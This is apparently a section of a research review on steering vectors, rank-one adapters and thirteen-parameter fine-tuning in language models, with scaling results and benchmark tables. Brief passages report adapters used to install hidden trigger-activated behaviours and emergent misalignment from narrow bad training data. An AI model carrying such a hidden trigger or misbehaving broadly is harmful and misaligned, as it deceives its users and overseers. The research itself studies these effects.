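*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) measured steering in five models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The effect on held-out examples was clearly positive in all five, ranging from 4.5 in Llama-70B to 22.9 in Gemma-2-27B on the study's scale. The second-largest was 7.1. A developer could expect steering to have some effect in a new model of this size, but couldn't predict how large it would be.

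### Are larger models harder to steer?

Three studies of size give three different answers. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) found that steering vectors had less effect in larger models and fitted the curve

$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x}.$$

If $x$ is the number of parameters in billions, the curve gives 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for 13B and 0.08 for 70B. Almost all of the drop is between 7B and 13B. The curve has three adjustable constants and there were only three models, so a close fit is weak evidence about other sizes. The paper suggests that the vector has less effect in larger models because they do more computation after it is applied.

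The trend went the other way in Pythia, a family of models built for research. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* reported successful steering for 5 of 23 concepts in the 160-million-parameter model and 9 of 23 in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The average effect grew about 3.4-fold, then levelled off between 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The audit of larger models also tested Qwen3 at several sizes up to 14 billion parameters and found no detectable trend.

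These results may be compatible. A very small model may lack a clear representation of the concept, so a larger model helps at first. Beyond that point, the effect may depend more on the dose relative to the residual stream, the layer and the model's training than on size. Family can also matter more than size. For instance, Gemma-3-4B's text collapsed at about a fifth of the push that other models of similar size could withstand.

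### Adapters made of linear neurons

Training offers another way to make a small intervention. LoRA adds a low-rank matrix to a weight matrix $W$, and at rank one the added matrix is the product of two vectors:

$$W' = W + w\,a^\top, \qquad W'x = Wx + (a\cdot x)\,w.$$

The added part computes one number, $a\cdot x$, and multiplies a fixed vector $w$ by it. This is a neuron without an activation function, with input direction $a$ and output direction $w$, both learned in training. If $W$ writes to the residual stream, the adapter has the same form as a gated steering vector, where $a\cdot x$ determines whether $w$ is added and how strongly.

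*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) trains a closely related adapter on the hidden state, $h + W_2\,\phi(W_1 h)$, where $\phi$ can be an activation function. The paper uses rank 8, which amounts to adding eight neurons, while rank 1 would add a single ordinary neuron.

One such unit can encode both a trigger and a response. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) uses rank-one adapters to install hidden behaviours, such as a response to a code at the end of a sentence. Each adapter changes a single matrix and has 22,528 trained parameters, 5,120 for reading and 17,408 for writing. The matrix is inside an MLP layer, so the layer's neurons still affect what reaches the residual stream.

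Researchers have used many of these units at once for reasoning. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) added a rank-1 LoRA to every attention and MLP matrix in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, for a total of 448 linear neurons. They trained them on 1,000 solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Test | Before training | Rank-one adapters | Full fine-tuning | Share of gain recovered |
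|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 23.3 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 73 |
| MATH500 | 83.4 | 91.0 | 92.2 | 86 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 49.0 | 58.1 | 59.1 | 90 |

The AIME scores are consistent with a test of 30 problems, so the gap between the adapters and full fine-tuning is only three problems. The adapters have less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model, but that is still several million.

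The whole set improved reasoning, but the researchers couldn't show that any single unit controlled it. Steering with individual directions from the adapters had little visible effect until the steering strength exceeded 50 times the normal activation. The model then tended to keep backtracking and writing "Wait". The researchers call the result inconclusive.

Small adapters can also cause broad, unwanted changes. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples behaves badly on unrelated requests. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found this effect with a single adapter as well as with adapters throughout the model, but it depended on small details of the training data. When a few good examples seemed to realign the model almost immediately, much of the apparent recovery came from differences in reply length. After the researchers matched the lengths, further training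 could repeatedly misalign and realign the model. A single adapter can have a rank above one, so these results don't establish that one linear neuron is enough.

### Thirteen trained numbers

A rank-one adapter still needs thousands of numbers to specify its two vectors. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, avoid this by taking the reading and writing directions from the model itself. Their method, TinyLoRA, breaks each weight matrix into its strongest input and output directions with a singular value decomposition, $W \approx U\Sigma V^\top$, and keeps the top two of each. The change to the matrix is

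$$\Delta W = U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^\top.$$

The $P_i$ are fixed random two-by-two matrices, and training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$. Many of the model's weight matrices can share the same $v_i$. If all of them share a single number $v$, training only scales a fixed change to the entire model.

Thirteen trained numbers are very different from 13 neurons, because in TinyLoRA they control the equivalent of up to 392 linear neurons. TinyLoRA changes seven matrices in each of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers, or 196 in total. Each change has rank two at most, which makes it equivalent to at most two linear neurons.

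Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K maths problems, once with reinforcement learning and once with supervised training. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote four solutions to each problem and received a reward for correct answers. In supervised training, it learned to predict reference solutions token by token. Before either kind of training, the model scored 76%.

| Trained numbers | Reinforcement learning | Supervised training |
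|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Supervised training worked best with at least a million trained parameters, which is consistent with the size of the adapters that Ward and colleagues trained on written solutions. Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to how much information the model has to absorb under each method. A reference solution includes wording and layout that don't affect whether the answer is right, but supervised training teaches the model to match all of it. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt, which depends only on the answer.

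The 15-point gain may be partly due to format. In a second experiment, on harder maths and with a different set-up, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training, compared with 76% in the first, so the first set-up evidently didn't bring out all of the model's ability. Training 13 numbers in the second experiment raised the score to 91.8%, about the same as full fine-tuning (91.7%).

The second experiment is a better test of the effect of model size because it covers six maths benchmarks, some much harder than GSM8K. The table gives average scores.

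| Trained numbers | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 40.3 |
| 16 (3B) or 13 (7B) | 37.1 | 50.1 |
| 252 (3B) or 196 (7B) | 45.0 | 53.2 |
| All | 48.0 | 55.2 |

The smallest update produced 29% of the full fine-tuning gain in the 3B model and 66% in the 7B model. Training a couple of hundred numbers raised this to 80% and 87%. Across the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer trained numbers to reach 95% of their best score. The researchers suggest that models with a trillion parameters might need only a handful of trained numbers for many tasks, but they are extrapolating to models more than a hundred times larger than those in these tables.

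Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained numbers as Llama models to reach the same performance. With 100 trained numbers, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 74% on GSM8K, compared with 60% for a Llama model of the same size. With fewer than five, Llama barely improved. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, which could explain part of its advantage.

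### Does a tiny update teach anything new?

Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 26 bytes, which is far too little to store methods for solving maths problems, so the methods must come from the frozen model. Morris and colleagues suggest that the update may change only the style of the answers, for example by making them longer, which gives the model more tokens in which to work out the solution.

Memorisation is also unlikely, because a 208-bit update can't store the answers to GSM8K's 7,500 training problems. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) builds on this idea, using TinyLoRA to prove limits on how far performance on new problems can fall below training performance.

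*Label-free steering* (2026) also suggests that small updates draw on existing abilities. It trains about 100,000 parameters by reinforcement learning, without giving the model any correct answers. The model solves each problem several times and is rewarded for solutions that agree with the majority. Any improvement must therefore build on answers that the model could already produce at least sometimes.

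Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, tested the idea more broadly, on 18 models from seven families. They trained one vector per layer and added it to the hidden state at every position, regardless of the input. Average accuracy across 17 tasks was 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for rank-8 LoRA and 62.0% for the unmodified models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the vectors had about 40,000 trained parameters, compared with 9.2 million for LoRA. Full fine-tuning reached only 71.8%, so the training set-up may not have suited it.

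Adding a constant vector is equivalent to steering with the gate always open. Its success suggests that a model can adapt to one task without an input-dependent gate, because the frozen layers already respond differently to each input. A gate would still be useful for keeping the steering from affecting other requests, but this comparison doesn't test that.

In another experiment, they trained a LoRA adapter as usual, then switched it on for only part of each run. It kept 83% of its gain when active only while the model read the prompt, and 12% when active only while the model wrote the answer. On these tasks, a gate that opened after the model began its answer would have missed most of the gain.

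The exceptions were tasks with arbitrary rules, such as a made-up table that pairs one word with another. Pretraining can't have taught the model such a table, yet the constant vectors learned it as well as LoRA did, so a small update can store some new information. Gröger and colleagues propose testing the model on inputs absent from training. They conclude that the update has brought out an existing ability if the gain persists, and that it has memorised the training items if the gain disappears.

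This test rules out simple memorisation, but it can't show how complete the ability was before training. The model may have had all the parts of a skill but been unable to combine them reliably until it was trained. The 13-number results are also limited to maths, where many base models are already strong and a program can check the answers.

### The largest models tested

The evidence for different kinds of small intervention comes from models of very different sizes.

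| Kind of result | Largest model in these studies |
|---|---|
| Same neuron recurring in separate training runs | GPT-2 medium (about 0.35 billion parameters) |
| Training with 13 numbers | Qwen3-8B |
| Gate of one leaky neuron between two models | Llama-2-13B |
| One trained constant vector per layer | Qwen3.6-27B |
| Rank-one adapters for reasoning | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Steering vector built in the same model | Qwen2.5-72B |
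| Pushing one MLP neuron | Llama-4-Scout (about 109 billion, of which 17 billion are active at each token) |
| Steering vector translated from a smaller model | Qwen3-235B |

All of these are open models. Da Silva and colleagues used only open models because steering requires access to a model's internal states, which companies don't give to users of their closed frontier models. The companies can run such experiments themselves and have published a few related ones. In 2024, Anthropic reported steering one of its Claude models with features learned by a sparse autoencoder rather than with single neurons. Google DeepMind's probes for cyberattacks use Gemini's hidden states to detect harmful requests, but they don't steer the reply.
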